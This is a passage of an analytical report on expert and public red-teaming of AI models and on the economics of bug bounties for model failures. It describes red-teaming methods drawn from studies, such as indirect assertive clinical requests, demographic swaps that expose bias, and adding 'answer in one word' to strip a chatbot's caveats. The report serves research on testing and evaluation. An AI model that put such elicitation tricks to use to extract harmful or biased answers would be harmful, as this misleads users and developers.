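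### What clinicians noticed

Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025), in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, brought together 80 people, including clinicians, students and engineers, with at least one doctor and one computer specialist at each table. Participants wrote questions that a doctor might really ask, and the organisers ruled out artificial provocations such as telling the model to play a racist doctor.

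The researchers ran the resulting 376 prompts on four versions of ChatGPT, which gave 1,504 answers. Two medical students graded each answer and a third settled disagreements. They found 20.1 per cent of the answers inappropriate. About half of these contained factual inaccuracies, a third contained bias, and some contained both.

Doctors should not expect one bad answer in five in practice, because participants deliberately wrote difficult prompts and graders also marked answers down for breaches of privacy, vagueness and excessive length. The comparison between versions is more informative because each received the same questions. GPT-3.5 gave inappropriate answers to 25.8 per cent of them, GPT-4 to 16.5 per cent and the later GPT-4o to 20.4 per cent. Chang and colleagues also report 81 prompts that GPT-3.5 handled acceptably but at least one newer version did not. Some of those reversals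 are probably due to chance, since each version answered each prompt only once.

Expertise helps people catch errors that a lay reader would probably miss, as in these three answers. A participant asked for advice on counselling a patient in pain, with three scientific references. The model cited three real papers and named the correct journals, but none of the papers supported its advice. Another answer stated that a patient had never been pregnant, although the notes listed a caesarean section. In the third, the model ruled out a type of heart attack because the pattern doctors use to identify it was absent from an electrical trace of the heart. A reviewer pointed out that the pattern can take hours to appear and might show up on a second trace.

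The clinicians' phrasing also affected the models' answers. Doctors once adjusted estimates of kidney function for Black patients, a practice medicine has largely abandoned. When participants asked directly whether the adjustment was necessary, the models usually warned against it. When they asked for a calculation with the old formula, the models tended to do it without comment. Chang and colleagues found that such indirect, assertive requests often led to bad answers, much as speaking with authority had at DEF CON. Busy doctors are more likely to request a calculation than to ask whether they should be making it, so a test of only direct questions would miss the problem.

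Participants also found biases by changing only a patient's race, sex or name. In its suggestions on counselling, ChatGPT stressed empathy when the patient was White, but proper record-keeping in case of legal action when the patient was Black. Chang and colleagues credit the mixed teams with much of this success, because clinicians supplied realistic and ethically awkward cases while technical participants knew how to make the models fail. But every team was mixed, so the results cannot show how much the clinicians contributed.

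The Defense Department assembled a larger group of medical testers. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes 'biases that could impact the military's healthcare system'* (2025) reported that more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts volunteered for an exercise that Humane Intelligence helped to run. They used fictional patients to test three well-known models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice, and produced more than 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases.

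The department mentioned demographic bias but disclosed little else, and it withheld the names of the models. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about the models' quality from the count of 800 findings. The exercise does show that a large organisation can persuade clinicians to take part before it puts a system into use. They produced about four findings each. The department also planned to turn the results into standard tests for future products.

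### Local and current knowledge

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran the nearest thing to a comparison between experts and the public. In November 2024 it brought together 54 specialists from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. They looked for cultural bias in four models, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and wrote as ordinary users would. In December, 308 people took part in an online version. Trained annotators checked the answers each group flagged, and IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) gives the totals.

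| | Specialists, in person | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54 | 308 |
| Answers flagged | 2,209 | 3,104 |
| Answers accepted | 1,335 | 1,887 |
| Share accepted | 60% | 61% |
| Accepted per person | 25 | 6 |

Annotators accepted almost the same share of answers from each group, which suggests that the public does not mainly submit rubbish. The specialists found four times as many biased answers per person, but this may have little to do with expertise. They had travelled to Singapore to take part and sat in a room together, whereas online participants could log in for a few minutes and never return. The online group may also have included people who knew the subject well. And a count of accepted answers gives obvious and subtle stereotypes equal weight, so the table would not show any advantage the specialists had in finding the subtle ones.

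Before the contest started, the specialists also identified the biases that mattered most in each country in a series of workshops. They added caste for India and physical appearance for South Korea to a more familiar list that included gender and religion. A tester who relied on an American list might never have thought to ask about caste.

Some of the most productive prompts sounded harmless. For example, asking which South Korean province had the prettiest people drew biased answers more readily than asking which had the ugliest. Prompts in regional languages produced 69 per cent of the specialists' accepted answers, and prompts in English produced 31 per cent. IMDA cautions that the testers' command of each language influenced this result. Even so, an English-only rule like the one at DEF CON in 2024 would have excluded most of these findings. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*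 (2026) tested for leaks of private data instead, so there is no second round on bias to show whether newer models do better.

Knowledge of the news goes out of date faster than knowledge of a culture. NewsGuard (2025), a company that tracks false claims in the media, tests ten leading chatbots on them every month. In its September 2025 report, the chatbots repeated falsehoods 35 per cent of the time, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. People have to keep finding new falsehoods to test, because questions written in 2024 cannot include a rumour that started in 2025.

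### What the findings cost

Prize money is the only cost that most organisers have published. The African challenge paid about $1.20 in prizes for each prompt it kept, the university contest about $47 for each prompt that the researchers reproduced, and the 2024 DEF CON event $37 for each report it received. These figures are hard to compare because the African challenge paid for single prompts that an AI judge accepted, while some of the DEF CON money went to evidence about a whole category of questions.

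Prizes are also likely to be a small part of the total cost. Each of the 1,504 answers in the ChatGPT study needed two readers, or at least 3,008 readings. Assuming five minutes per reading, that is about 250 hours of work by people with medical training. Chang and colleagues found that the errors were often subtle and slow to verify. IMDA described human testing and annotation as very resource-intensive and is looking for ways to automate them.

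### Experts and automated testing

As of late 2026, AI testers seem well able to catch some of the errors that clinicians found. A model with a search tool can open a cited paper and check whether it supports the claim. Once someone has written a suitable case, software can change the patient's race and compare the answers thousands of times.

The heart attack question is harder to automate, because the tester has to know that a second trace might change the diagnosis. If a model wrongly treats one clear trace as enough, a similar model acting as judge may make the same mistake and pass the answer. The research organisation RAND describes existing AI judges as poorly aligned with experts, particularly in specialised scientific fields and on safety, although it also calls expert grading slow and expensive. The African challenge used recent AI judges to decide which entries to keep, so its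 results cannot show what such judges overlook.

Some evidence supports combining human testing with automation. Bullwinkel et al. (2024), in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, argue from Microsoft's experience that automation covers more ground but people remain crucial. Kucenko and colleagues describe an experiment in which 83 students, in 36 teams, searched for groups of people on whom a prediction model performed badly. Teams that combined their own analysis with automated search did better than those that relied on automation alone. Both results come from earlier-generation tools, and the students were not testing a language model.

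The strongest argument for using experts may be that they help decide what to test before testing begins. Asian specialists decided that caste belonged on the list, and clinicians knew that a doctor would ask for the calculation without asking whether it was appropriate. Given such a question, an AI tester can produce many variations. It might also generate such questions unprompted, but the ChatGPT study cannot show how often current systems do this because its newest model dates from 2024.

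None of these studies had experts, lay people and AI testers test the same model. A fair trial would give each group the same subject and budget, and have specialists check the reports without knowing who had submitted them. Raw totals would favour the AI testers, which can try thousands of prompts for the price of an hour with an expert such as a pharmacist. The figure that matters to a developer is the number of serious failures that the experts found and the AI testers missed. If that number were close to zero, there would be little reason to pay experts to search.

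## How rewards shape what gets reported

In July 2024 Google more than tripled the top reward in its main bug bounty, from $31,337 to $101,010, having barely changed its rewards since 2013. It left rewards in two smaller programmes unchanged. The increase is the best evidence so far of what a developer gets for paying more, although it concerns security bugs, not false answers.

Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, analysed 957 distinct bugs that 487 people reported to the main programme in 2023 and 2024. All six authors are affiliated with Google, which gave them access to its payment records and its reviewers' labels. They picked out valuable bugs in three ways: by the part of Google affected, with "Tier 0" for faults of global impact; by severity; and by "merit", a label that reviewers give to exceptionally good reports. For each kind they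 calculated an elasticity:

elasticity = percentage change in bugs per month ÷ percentage change in average payment per bug

At an elasticity of 1, doubling the payment doubles the number of bugs. At 0.2, it adds only a fifth.

| Kind of bug | Bugs a month, before and after | Rise in bugs | Rise in average payment | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 to 48.3 | 37% | 177% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
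| High or critical severity | 9.9 to 15.3 | 55% | 230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | 1.5 to 4.7 | 211% | 157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Tier 0 | about 0.3 to 3.3 | about 900% | about 124% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

The approximate figures for Tier 0 follow from other figures Wang and colleagues give. They correspond to about six bugs in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after it, and the interval is wide because these counts are small.

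After Google raised its rewards, the average payment nearly tripled and the number of bugs reported rose by about a third. The bigger change was in where people found them. The share affecting ordinary products such as YouTube fell by half, even though Google had raised the rewards for those too, while the share in Tier 0 rose about sevenfold. People seem to have moved from middling targets to valuable ones. But the number of high-severity bugs rose hardly more than the total, so whether money attracts better bugs depends on whether "better" means more severe or in a more valuable target.

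Google did not choose at random which reporters would get higher rewards, so something else may have caused part of the change. Wang and colleagues fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after July and measured the jump between them. For Tier 0 they found a jump of 2.3 bugs a month, which chance would rarely produce (p = 0.028). For all bugs the estimate was ten a month, with an interval from −8 to 28. Looking for a jump is also a crude test because a difficult bug can take months to find. In October 2024 Google launched a separate programme for its Cloud products. When Wang and colleagues removed Cloud bugs from the data, the total no longer rose, though Tier 0 and high-merit bugs still did.

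There are other reasons for caution. Google changed the categories in its reward table when it raised the amounts, so reviewers may have placed some later bugs in Tier 0 that they would previously have put elsewhere. In the two smaller programmes, the average payment rose by 76 per cent although the posted rewards did not change, so the average payment is a noisy measure of what reporters expected to earn. Reports of Tier 0 and high-merit bugs also tapered off in late 2025, perhaps because reporters had already found the easier ones.

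After Google raised its rewards, about as many people as before sent it their first report each month, but a small group of the newcomers was unusually productive. Established reporters also found more of the valuable bugs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the programme attracts both professionals, who earn a good part of their income from bounties and choose the programmes that pay best, and incidental reporters, who come across a bug while using a product. Once the reward is enough to justify writing up the bug, raising it further makes little difference to incidental reporters.

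A pharmacist who notices a wrong dose in a chatbot's answer has found the error by chance, so raising the reward from $500 to $1,500 might produce few extra reports from pharmacists unless some of them began searching for errors as a regular source of income. Google may have drawn its productive newcomers from other companies' bounty programs, but no comparable group of people searches for false answers.

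### What reporters want

Hackers on HackerOne responded just as weakly to money. In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) used data on more than 50,000 valid reports from 2014 to early 2020 and estimated that the elasticity of valid reports with respect to bounty size was 0.1 to 0.2 for the median programme. By their figures, doubling the bounty went with about half an extra valid report a month at a programme that would otherwise receive four. They concluded that hackers work largely for reasons other than money, so companies with small budgets can still benefit. HackerOne employed Ng and has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells bounty programmes to such companies, but the estimated elasticity closely matches Google's figure for all bugs.

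Sridhar and Ng could not account for severity, so they think their estimate is probably too low. HackerOne's programme managers also suggested to them that beginners care little about price, while the best hackers, who have more offers, care a good deal. Google's data later supported this view.

Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, asked 56 bug hunters to list what mattered to them, had 159 rate the resulting factors, and interviewed 24. Money ranked as the most important benefit, followed by learning and enjoyment. Reputation came second to last, ahead of merchandise and other non-cash rewards. The published scores imply that a hunter would rank money above reputation about 80 per cent of the time, but above learning only 53 per cent of the time.

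This ranking is compatible with a low elasticity, because people may refuse to search without pay and still be unable to find twice as many bugs for twice the money. Some people also ignore the largest rewards, such as an advertised maximum of $100,000, because they don't expect to earn them. Three interviewees looked mainly at what a programme paid for low- and medium-severity bugs, because they thought they were unlikely to find a critical one.

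The survey's respondents were mostly men under 30, and many wanted to become better hackers. A pharmacist learns little pharmacy from correcting a chatbot, so a bounty for factual failures would largely lack the second most important attraction, the chance to improve one's skills. Money, professional credit or concern for patients would have to make up for it.

### The race to find a fault

A security bounty has to compete with crime. In the model that Gal-Or and colleagues built, the developer begins by posting one bounty for severe faults and another for minor ones. Friendly and hostile hackers see the amounts and decide how hard to search for a severe fault, and whoever finds it first takes the whole gain. A friendly hacker's effort is

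K(p + r) / [c(n + m)]

where K is the chance that the product contains a severe fault, p is the bounty, r is the value of recognition to the hacker, c reflects the cost of searching, and n and m are the numbers of friendly and hostile hackers. The formula for a hostile hacker has the expected proceeds of crime, W, in place of p + r, and a separate search cost, h, in place of c. A higher bounty makes friendly hackers search harder, so they are more likely to get there first.

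If an attack would cost the developer L, its most profitable bounty for a severe fault is

p = ½[L + (c/h)W − r] − c(n + m)(n + m − 1) / (2mK)

The bounty rises with the developer's potential loss and with the criminals' potential gain. The developer can cut it by 50 cents for each extra dollar that recognition is worth to the people searching. When many people are searching, a bigger bounty does little to change who wins. The saving from recognition may be small in practice, given how low the hackers in Akgul and colleagues' survey rated reputation.

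A false answer offers criminals little to steal, so the paid reporter's usual rival is an ordinary user who notices the error and posts it, or a journalist or critic who goes looking for one. Gal-Or and colleagues' treatment of minor faults fits this situation better, because there the developer is worried about users finding the fault. The most profitable bounty is

p = dL / 2

where d is the chance that a user will discover the fault if no hacker reports it first, and L is what that discovery would cost the developer. Suppose, as an illustration, that d is 20 per cent and L is $50,000. The expected loss is $10,000, and the developer offers $5,000. It stops at half because a higher bounty makes a report more likely but also raises the price of reports that it would have received for less.

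The formula sets low bounties for some dangerous factual errors. Many people could follow plausible but wrong advice about a dose without realising that the chatbot was at fault. Then d is close to zero, and so is the bounty, even though only an expert would catch the error. A developer that pays only to avoid embarrassment will underpay for the errors that experts are best placed to find. To set sensible bounties, it would have to count harm to users as a loss whether or not anybody complains.

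Gal-Or and colleagues' model also separates friendly searchers from hostile ones, but a person who finds a false answer can choose either role. They assume that hackers who join a bounty follow its rule on private reporting, because breaking it can bring legal trouble and damage their reputation. A pharmacist who posts a screenshot of a chatbot's mistake normally risks neither, and colleagues may be grateful for the post.

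### Reporting or posting

A simple inequality, offered only as an illustration, sets out the pharmacist's choice. Let q be the chance that the developer accepts a private report, P the payment, C the value of being credited, and E the cost of the extra work needed to document the failure. Posting at once brings attention worth A. If the developer rejects the report, the pharmacist can still post, but the delay leaves only a fraction s of that value. Reporting is the better choice if

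q(P + C) + (1 − q)sA − E > A

Rearranging this gives the largest value of A at which the pharmacist still reports privately. The amounts below are invented. In the starting case, the developer accepts 30 per cent of reports and pays $500, credit is worth $100, the extra work costs $100, and posting after a rejection is worth half as much as posting straight away.

| Change to the starting case | Pharmacist reports if posting is worth less than |
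|---|---|
| None | $123 |
| Payment doubles to $1,000 | $354 |
| Acceptance rises to 80% | $422 |
| Quick decisions preserve 90% of the value of posting | $216 |
| Rules forbid posting even after a rejection | $80 |

With these numbers, clearer rules that raise the acceptance rate do more than doubling the payment, if reporters can meet them without much extra work. Banning reporters from posting rejected reports backfires because it makes private reporting riskier. Other amounts would change the order, but bug hunters also say that acceptance and speed matter. Akgul and colleagues found that bug hunters' worst problem was slow or missing replies, followed by disappointing decisions about their reports. Two interviewees sometimes kept potential bugs to themselves to avoid arguments about scope.

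Some chatbot errors attract far more attention than others when posted online. An answer that recommends eating rocks will amuse millions of people, while one that confuses two blood-pressure drugs will interest a few pharmacists. Experts will therefore tend to report dull errors to the bounty program and post absurd ones. This may be good for safety, since dull errors can do more damage, but it frustrates a developer that set up the bounty to keep absurd answers off social media. Few developers could pay enough to match the appeal of the attention that a widely shared screenshot brings, and the finder often cannot tell in advance which screenshot will spread.

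Many people who notice an error probably do neither. In a HackerOne survey, hackers who had kept quiet about a flaw most often blamed the lack of a clear way to report it. HackerOne sells reporting channels, so it has an interest in the result, but a simple form would cost little to try. For an expert with no audience, A is close to zero, so the expert compares q(P + C) with E. In the starting case, the expert would expect $180 for $100 worth of work.

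Bounties that attract private reports can also reduce what the public learns about model failures. Rethink Priorities warned that if developers require submissions to stay private, bounties could pay people not to publish examples they would have found and shared anyway.

### Paying more for confident mistakes

A flat payment encourages people to report whatever failures are easiest to find, as the $50 payments at DEF CON showed. One remedy is to pay more for worse errors. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) described a game in which people earned more for finding mistakes that a model had made with greater confidence.

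Attenberg and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to look for hateful web pages that a classifier had missed. Workers earned a cent for taking part and up to 50 cents for a page that the classifier misclassified. The classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, identified pages containing hate speech so that advertisers could avoid them. Random checks find few of these errors because fewer than one page in a thousand contains hate speech. If a classifier catches 95 per cent of those pages, an inspector has to read about 20,000 random pages to find one that it missed.

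The early designs did not work well. At first, workers waited up to several hours for human judges to decide whether they had succeeded. Attenberg and colleagues then showed them the classifier's output immediately. Some workers used this to look for harmless pages that the classifier wrongly flagged as hateful, which were much easier to find than hateful pages that it missed. Others submitted random pages and claimed every time that the classifier was wrong.

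Attenberg and colleagues split the game into two tasks, one for finding missed hate speech and one for finding false alarms. In the first task, software could immediately reject any page that the classifier had clearly flagged. They also tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence. A hateful page that it labeled harmless with high confidence earned the full 50 cents, and one that it labeled with low confidence earned less.

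In the final version, 27 per cent of the pages submitted in the hate-speech game exposed an error, compared with 9 per cent of those that inspectors checked in a sample spread evenly across the classifier's confidence scores. For a second classifier, which looked for adult content, the figures were just over 25 per cent and 16 per cent. About a quarter of the errors that players found were made with complete confidence. Many of the errors also followed patterns that another program could learn, which suggests that players had found systematic weaknesses rather than isolated mistakes. The trial compared the game with sampling, not with a game that paid a flat bonus, so it does not show how much the graded payment contributed.

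*Beat the Machine* relied on a numerical score that the classifier gave every page. A chatbot's confidence is harder to measure. A reviewer could ask the chatbot the same question 20 times and count how often it gives the false answer, or ask it to estimate the chance that its answer is right. It makes sense to pay more for an error that the model repeats without caveats, because users are more likely to believe it than one surrounded by warnings.

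Reporters and developers could both manipulate such a scheme. A reporter can add "answer in one word" to a question, which removes the caveats the model would otherwise have included, so reviewers would need to run the question without that instruction. A developer could train its model to attach a disclaimer to everything it writes, which would reduce the payments without making the answers more accurate.

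Directing people's search can also keep them from collecting easy errors. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* proposes extracting simple rules that approximate how a model reaches its confident predictions, and giving people those rules as a guide. This again suits classifiers better than chatbots, whose answers seldom follow simple rules.

### Bounties, prizes, credit and fees

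Suppose a pharmacist values an hour at $100 and needs ten hours to document a systematic flaw. If reviewers accept 30 per cent of such reports, a bounty paid only for accepted reports has to be about $3,300 to cover the pharmacist's time on average. The top tier at DEF CON paid $500, which was enough for enthusiasts at a convention. A fixed fee of $1,000 for the same ten hours would cost the developer just as much per accepted report, and the pharmacist would be paid even if the report was rejected.

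The bounty has an advantage over a fee when people already know of a failure. Someone who has seen a chatbot confuse two drugs all week expects a much better chance of acceptance than 30 per cent and will report it for a smaller reward. A fee gives that person no particular reason to come forward. But paying per finding also encourages reporters to split one flaw into several, for instance by reporting separately that a model invents Nevada laws and that it invents Utah laws.

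Developers can add bonuses for the kind of report they want. When OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026, it also introduced a multiplier for high-quality reports, five loyalty tiers and separate pools of money for testing new features, as Pogorelec reported. For factual failures, the multiplier could reward reports based on a careful sample of answers. Loyalty tiers would not help a specialist who finds one serious error a year, and if they depend on volume, they encourage regular reporters to submit trivial findings.

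A contest caps the developer's spending, but its entrants are even less likely to be paid. OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest in 2022 drew 1,500 entries for 20 prizes, each worth $500 in credit for using OpenAI's models. That averages less than $7 in credit per entry. According to Rethink Priorities, one researcher felt that the entries had taught OpenAI's staff nothing valuable, although they supplied more examples of known problems. The researcher mainly blamed the contest's design and would in future require a portfolio of examples that pointed to a specific problem. When prizes are this small and entries take so little effort, the sensible strategy is to send several quick ones. A contest also encourages people to save up failures until it opens, and to choose those that will impress the judges over those that matter most.

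Public credit costs less than cash and may appeal more to experts than to hackers. A university researcher's career depends partly on publications, so authorship of a paper on a model's medical errors could be worth more than $500 to them, though it would be worth much less to a pharmacist in a shop. Credit also takes months to arrive and loses value as the list of names grows. People can contribute just enough to be listed, and those who want a striking publication may exaggerate their findings. A developer that offers authorship has to let the paper appear, which limits how long it can keep the failures private.

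ERROR, a programme modelled on bug bounties, pays specialists a fee plus bonuses to look for mistakes in influential published scientific papers. Malte Elson, a psychologist at the University of Bern, started it with two colleagues in 2024, and it aims to cover more than a hundred papers in four years. Reviewers receive at least $285 if they find nothing and more than $1,000 if they find significant errors, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Cash reward for finding errors in influential articles*. They get another $2,835 if their work leads to a recommendation to retract the paper.

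ERROR pays people even if they find no errors, so it produces a record of sound papers as well as faulty ones. Its organisers want to estimate how common errors are and whether finding them is worth the money, according to the University of Zurich's *ERЯOR*. An ordinary bounty cannot provide either estimate, because people who find nothing do not send a report. A developer that paid 20 pharmacists a fee to test 200 questions each would learn its model's failure rate on those questions, even if most pharmacists found no systematic flaw.

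A reviewer can collect the fee after only glancing at a paper and declaring it sound. The bonuses tempt reviewers to exaggerate minor errors, because a fatal flaw pays more than ten times as much as a clean result. An AI developer could discourage careless work by planting a few known errors among the questions and checking whether the expert catches them. To discourage exaggeration, it could have someone with no stake in the payment decide how serious each error is.

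ERROR also pays authors whose papers it examines 250 Swiss francs for preparing files and answering questions, as Elson explained in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *Pay Researchers to Spot Errors in Published Papers*. Reviewers examine a paper only if its authors agree, according to The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*, and researchers who doubt their own results have good reason to refuse. A developer that decides which subjects experts may test can also avoid scrutiny, for example by paying generously for errors in geography but never opening the bounty to pharmacists.

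## Checking reports and limiting worthless ones

A bounty can attract more reports than anyone has time to check. Curl, a free data transfer tool installed billions of times, has a security team of seven experienced developers. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that assessing one report took from hours to several days and usually involved several team members. The team was then getting three or four reports a week, most of which did not describe a real security problem.

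That proportion is normal. Sophos, a security company, has paid for 1,343 of the 7,091 submissions it has received since December 2017, or 19 per cent, according to its *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*. In 2025, reports became easier to write. Stenberg's slides for a talk in October 2026, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describe one report that attributed a fault to a function that did not exist and included an invented record of the resulting crash. A chatbot can write such a report in a minute, but someone who knows the code has to read it before rejecting it. *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation*, from Bugcrowd, a platform that competes with HackerOne, makes the same point about bounties in general. Bugcrowd's queue grew by 334 per cent in three weeks in early 2026, almost entirely because of poor submissions.

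### How curl, Google and GitHub responded

Curl first tried to discourage AI-written reports. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, Stenberg added a question to the form asking whether the reporter had used AI. Three or four people admitted it, and then people stopped admitting it. Banning people did not work well because they could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little.

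At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports and moved them from HackerOne to GitHub, a code-sharing site. Submissions fell sharply. Stenberg wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the change of site might have been part of the reason. Curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March because GitHub's system lacked features such as private comments for the team, but it did not resume payments.

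The reports came back anyway. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that by April they were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, but were much better. The team confirmed 15 to 16 per cent as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the flood, and more of the others described real bugs. In October, *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that invented reports had practically disappeared, although all of the hundreds of reports that had recently arrived involved AI to some extent. Curl's experience shows that a programme can be flooded with reports even when it pays no one. It does not show how much removing the money helped, because better AI models probably explain much of the improvement.

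Accurate reports are harder to deal with than nonsense because they take longer to assess. In his weekly message of 24 October 2026, Stenberg mentioned a stretch of about ten new reports a day. Two days later, curl began requiring people to file reports of low or medium severity in public, where outsiders can help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) expected the rule to cover more than 90 per cent of submissions and described the main developers as overloaded. Many of the new reports involved odd combinations of settings that nobody was likely to use. Curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* now states that the project never offers rewards.

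Google still pays for most kinds of security report. In March 2026, it began to demand stronger proof for some submissions to its open-source programme (CSO Online, *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*, 2026). It nevertheless began the freeze already described on 1 October, announcing that the "vast majority" of the automated submissions were invalid. The programme still accepts reports about its supply chain, meaning the systems that build and distribute the software (Poireault, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, 2026). Google plans to redesign the programme and give an update in the first quarter of 2027.

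Google and Stenberg may be describing similar reports, although their complaints seem to contradict each other. A report that accurately describes a harmless bug is correct in Stenberg's sense but invalid under the rules of a security bounty. Even at curl, about 85 per cent of the improved reports did not describe a vulnerability.

HackerOne also paused its Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for faults in widely used open-source software, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (April 2026). GitHub kept its own bounty open, but in May it began to require a working demonstration of each fault and told reporters to check any AI output themselves. Minor findings that lead only to a small change in the code or documentation now earn branded merchandise instead of cash. Under that rule, the invented laws that led the DEF CON organisers to add a warning to OLMo's model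 card might have earned only merchandise.

Since 27 July, GitHub (2026) has paid the public between $250 for a low-severity fault and $10,000 for a critical one. People it invites to a private tier get from $1,000 to $30,000 or more. They can qualify for that tier with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low ones. Newcomers to the public programme can send up to four reports before they need a good enough record on HackerOne.

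Other programmes have also introduced barriers to reporting. Bugcrowd bans accounts that submit ten or more invalid reports and requires proof of identity for many of its bounties. Cantina, a platform for reporting faults in cryptocurrency software, lets programmes require a deposit, for example $10. Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, makes reporters destroy a small amount of its currency with each submission and gives no refunds. Immunefi, another cryptocurrency platform, limits new reporters to one submission a day until they have earned a payment.

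A bounty for false answers could bring a worse flood of reports than curl's, because a language model with a failure rate above zero can produce new wrong answers indefinitely, while curl has a finite number of faults that its team can repair one by one. Another AI system can find the wrong answers, look up the correct facts and write accurate reports, which barriers against invalid reports would not stop. Paying only for systematic flaws would help, and so would limiting how many reports one person can have open at once, which would make people choose their best findings. The curl project already has such a limit for proposed changes to its code, and recently cut it to two per contributor.

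### When barriers help the developer

Barriers to reporting leave reviewers with less to read, but they also discourage people who would have found real faults. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, worked out when barriers benefit the developer overall. They started from Gal-Or and colleagues' model, in which friendly and hostile hackers race to find a severe fault, and added an entry requirement for reporters and a cost to the developer of processing reports. The entry requirement could be, for example, a deposit or the time needed to build a demonstration. It does not affect attackers, because they never submit a report.

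As more reporters join, each has less chance of being first, so the expected payoff from searching falls. People keep joining until that payoff only just covers the cost of the barrier:

π(n) = f

where π(n) is a reporter's expected payoff when n reporters take part and f is the cost of the barrier. A higher barrier therefore means fewer reporters. The developer's cost is

C = K(m·b·L + n·a·p) + β·n·e

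Here K is the chance that the product contains a severe fault, m is the number of attackers, and b is the chance that a particular attacker finds the fault first. If an attacker does, the developer loses L. The chance that a particular reporter finds it first and earns the bounty p is a. The last term is the cost of triage, where e is each reporter's search effort and β is the burden of processing the reports that one unit of effort produces.

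In the main example, Oyama and colleagues raise f from 0.1285 to 0.1750, and the number of reporters falls from 25.8 to 8.8. Those who remain search harder because they have fewer rivals, but total effort falls from 9.25 to 3.68. Attackers then win more often, which costs the developer an extra 1.18 even after the saving on bounties. The saving on triage is 5.57 × β, which equals this extra cost when β is about 0.21 (1.18 / 5.57).

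| Triage burden (β) | Cost with the low barrier | Cost with the high barrier | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 | +1.18 |
| 0.2 | 14.95 | 15.01 | +0.06 |
| 0.4 | 16.80 | 15.75 | −1.05 |
| 0.8 | 20.50 | 17.22 | −3.28 |

These units exist only in the model, so a company can't compare its own β with 0.21, but the direction of the result is still useful. The more a developer would lose from an attack, the heavier its triage burden must be before a barrier is worthwhile. If the loss is 10 instead of 30, the threshold falls to 0.118, and if it is 100, the threshold rises to 0.849.

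The result also assumes that the developer leaves its bounty unchanged. A developer that keeps adjusting the bounty can reduce the number of reporters by offering less, and in the main example it never gains from a barrier. More seriously, the model contains no worthless reports and assigns every report the same processing cost, so it leaves out the main benefit that the platforms wanted. Oyama and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that a filter that removed only worthless reports would be better than a barrier, because it would save the same work without driving anyone away.

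A platform may not notice the damage a barrier does. In the example, each remaining reporter's chance of winning rises from 1.7 to 2.3 per cent, so average earnings look better even though the group finds less overall.

In the model, discouraged reporters leave. But someone who gives up on reporting a false answer may post it publicly instead, so a barrier to reporting could create the publicity the bounty was supposed to prevent. However, one embarrassing answer usually harms a developer much less than a serious security breach, which makes a barrier easier to justify.

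### Making it worthwhile to check first

Reporters can often check a suspected fault more cheaply than the developer can, but a simple bounty gives them little reason to do so. Suppose someone has ten suspected errors, three of them real, and checking each takes $10 worth of time. If a valid report pays $100 and an invalid one carries no penalty, the reporter earns $300 by submitting all ten unchecked, but only $200 after the cost of checking them first.

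If the developer deducts $20 for each invalid report, the unchecked batch earns only $160, while checking first leaves $200. In general, checking pays if

(1 − v)D > c

where v is the share of suspicions that are correct, D is the deduction and c is the cost of checking one. With these numbers, the deduction has to exceed about $14.

*Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) models this problem and compares existing approaches, such as requiring a minimum level of accuracy, with a new scheme that rewards validation and lets each reporter decide how much of it to do. The new scheme's advantage is clearest for people who are usually right. Suppose a pharmacist's suspicions are correct 90 per cent of the time, checking one costs her $10, and reviewing a report costs the developer $20. Each check saves the developer $2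 on average, so it wastes $8. A fixed deduction for each invalid report, equal to the cost of reviewing it, leaves the pharmacist free to skip the check but gives a careless reporter a reason to do it.

Deductions for rejected reports work only if reviewers are usually right too. If reviewers reject valid reports, the deductions punish people who did the work, and Oyama and colleagues point out that the risk of wrongful rejection discourages people just as a fee does. Cantina addresses part of this problem by returning deposits for rejected reports made in good faith and keeping them only for spam and careless AI submissions.

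### Doctors and historians with no record

A cardiologist who notices a dangerous pattern in a chatbot's answers probably has no account on HackerOne. Under GitHub's rules, the cardiologist could send four reports at first. If reviewers accept 30 per cent of reports from such newcomers, about a quarter of the newcomers will use up all four without an acceptance (0.7⁴). At curl's acceptance rate of 15 per cent, about half will. In 2026 the developers of Node.js, software for running programs on web servers, went further and stopped accepting reports from people with no record. Such a rule would exclude experts such as historians, who can't build up a record by finding security faults first.

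Other barriers would do less harm. A limit of one report a day would hardly affect a specialist who finds one error a year. A $10 deposit is small next to the value of a specialist's time, but having to buy cryptocurrency to pay it would put off many historians. Identity checks could even help, because a developer that knows who a reporter is can look up their medical licence or publications and accept those instead of a platform record.

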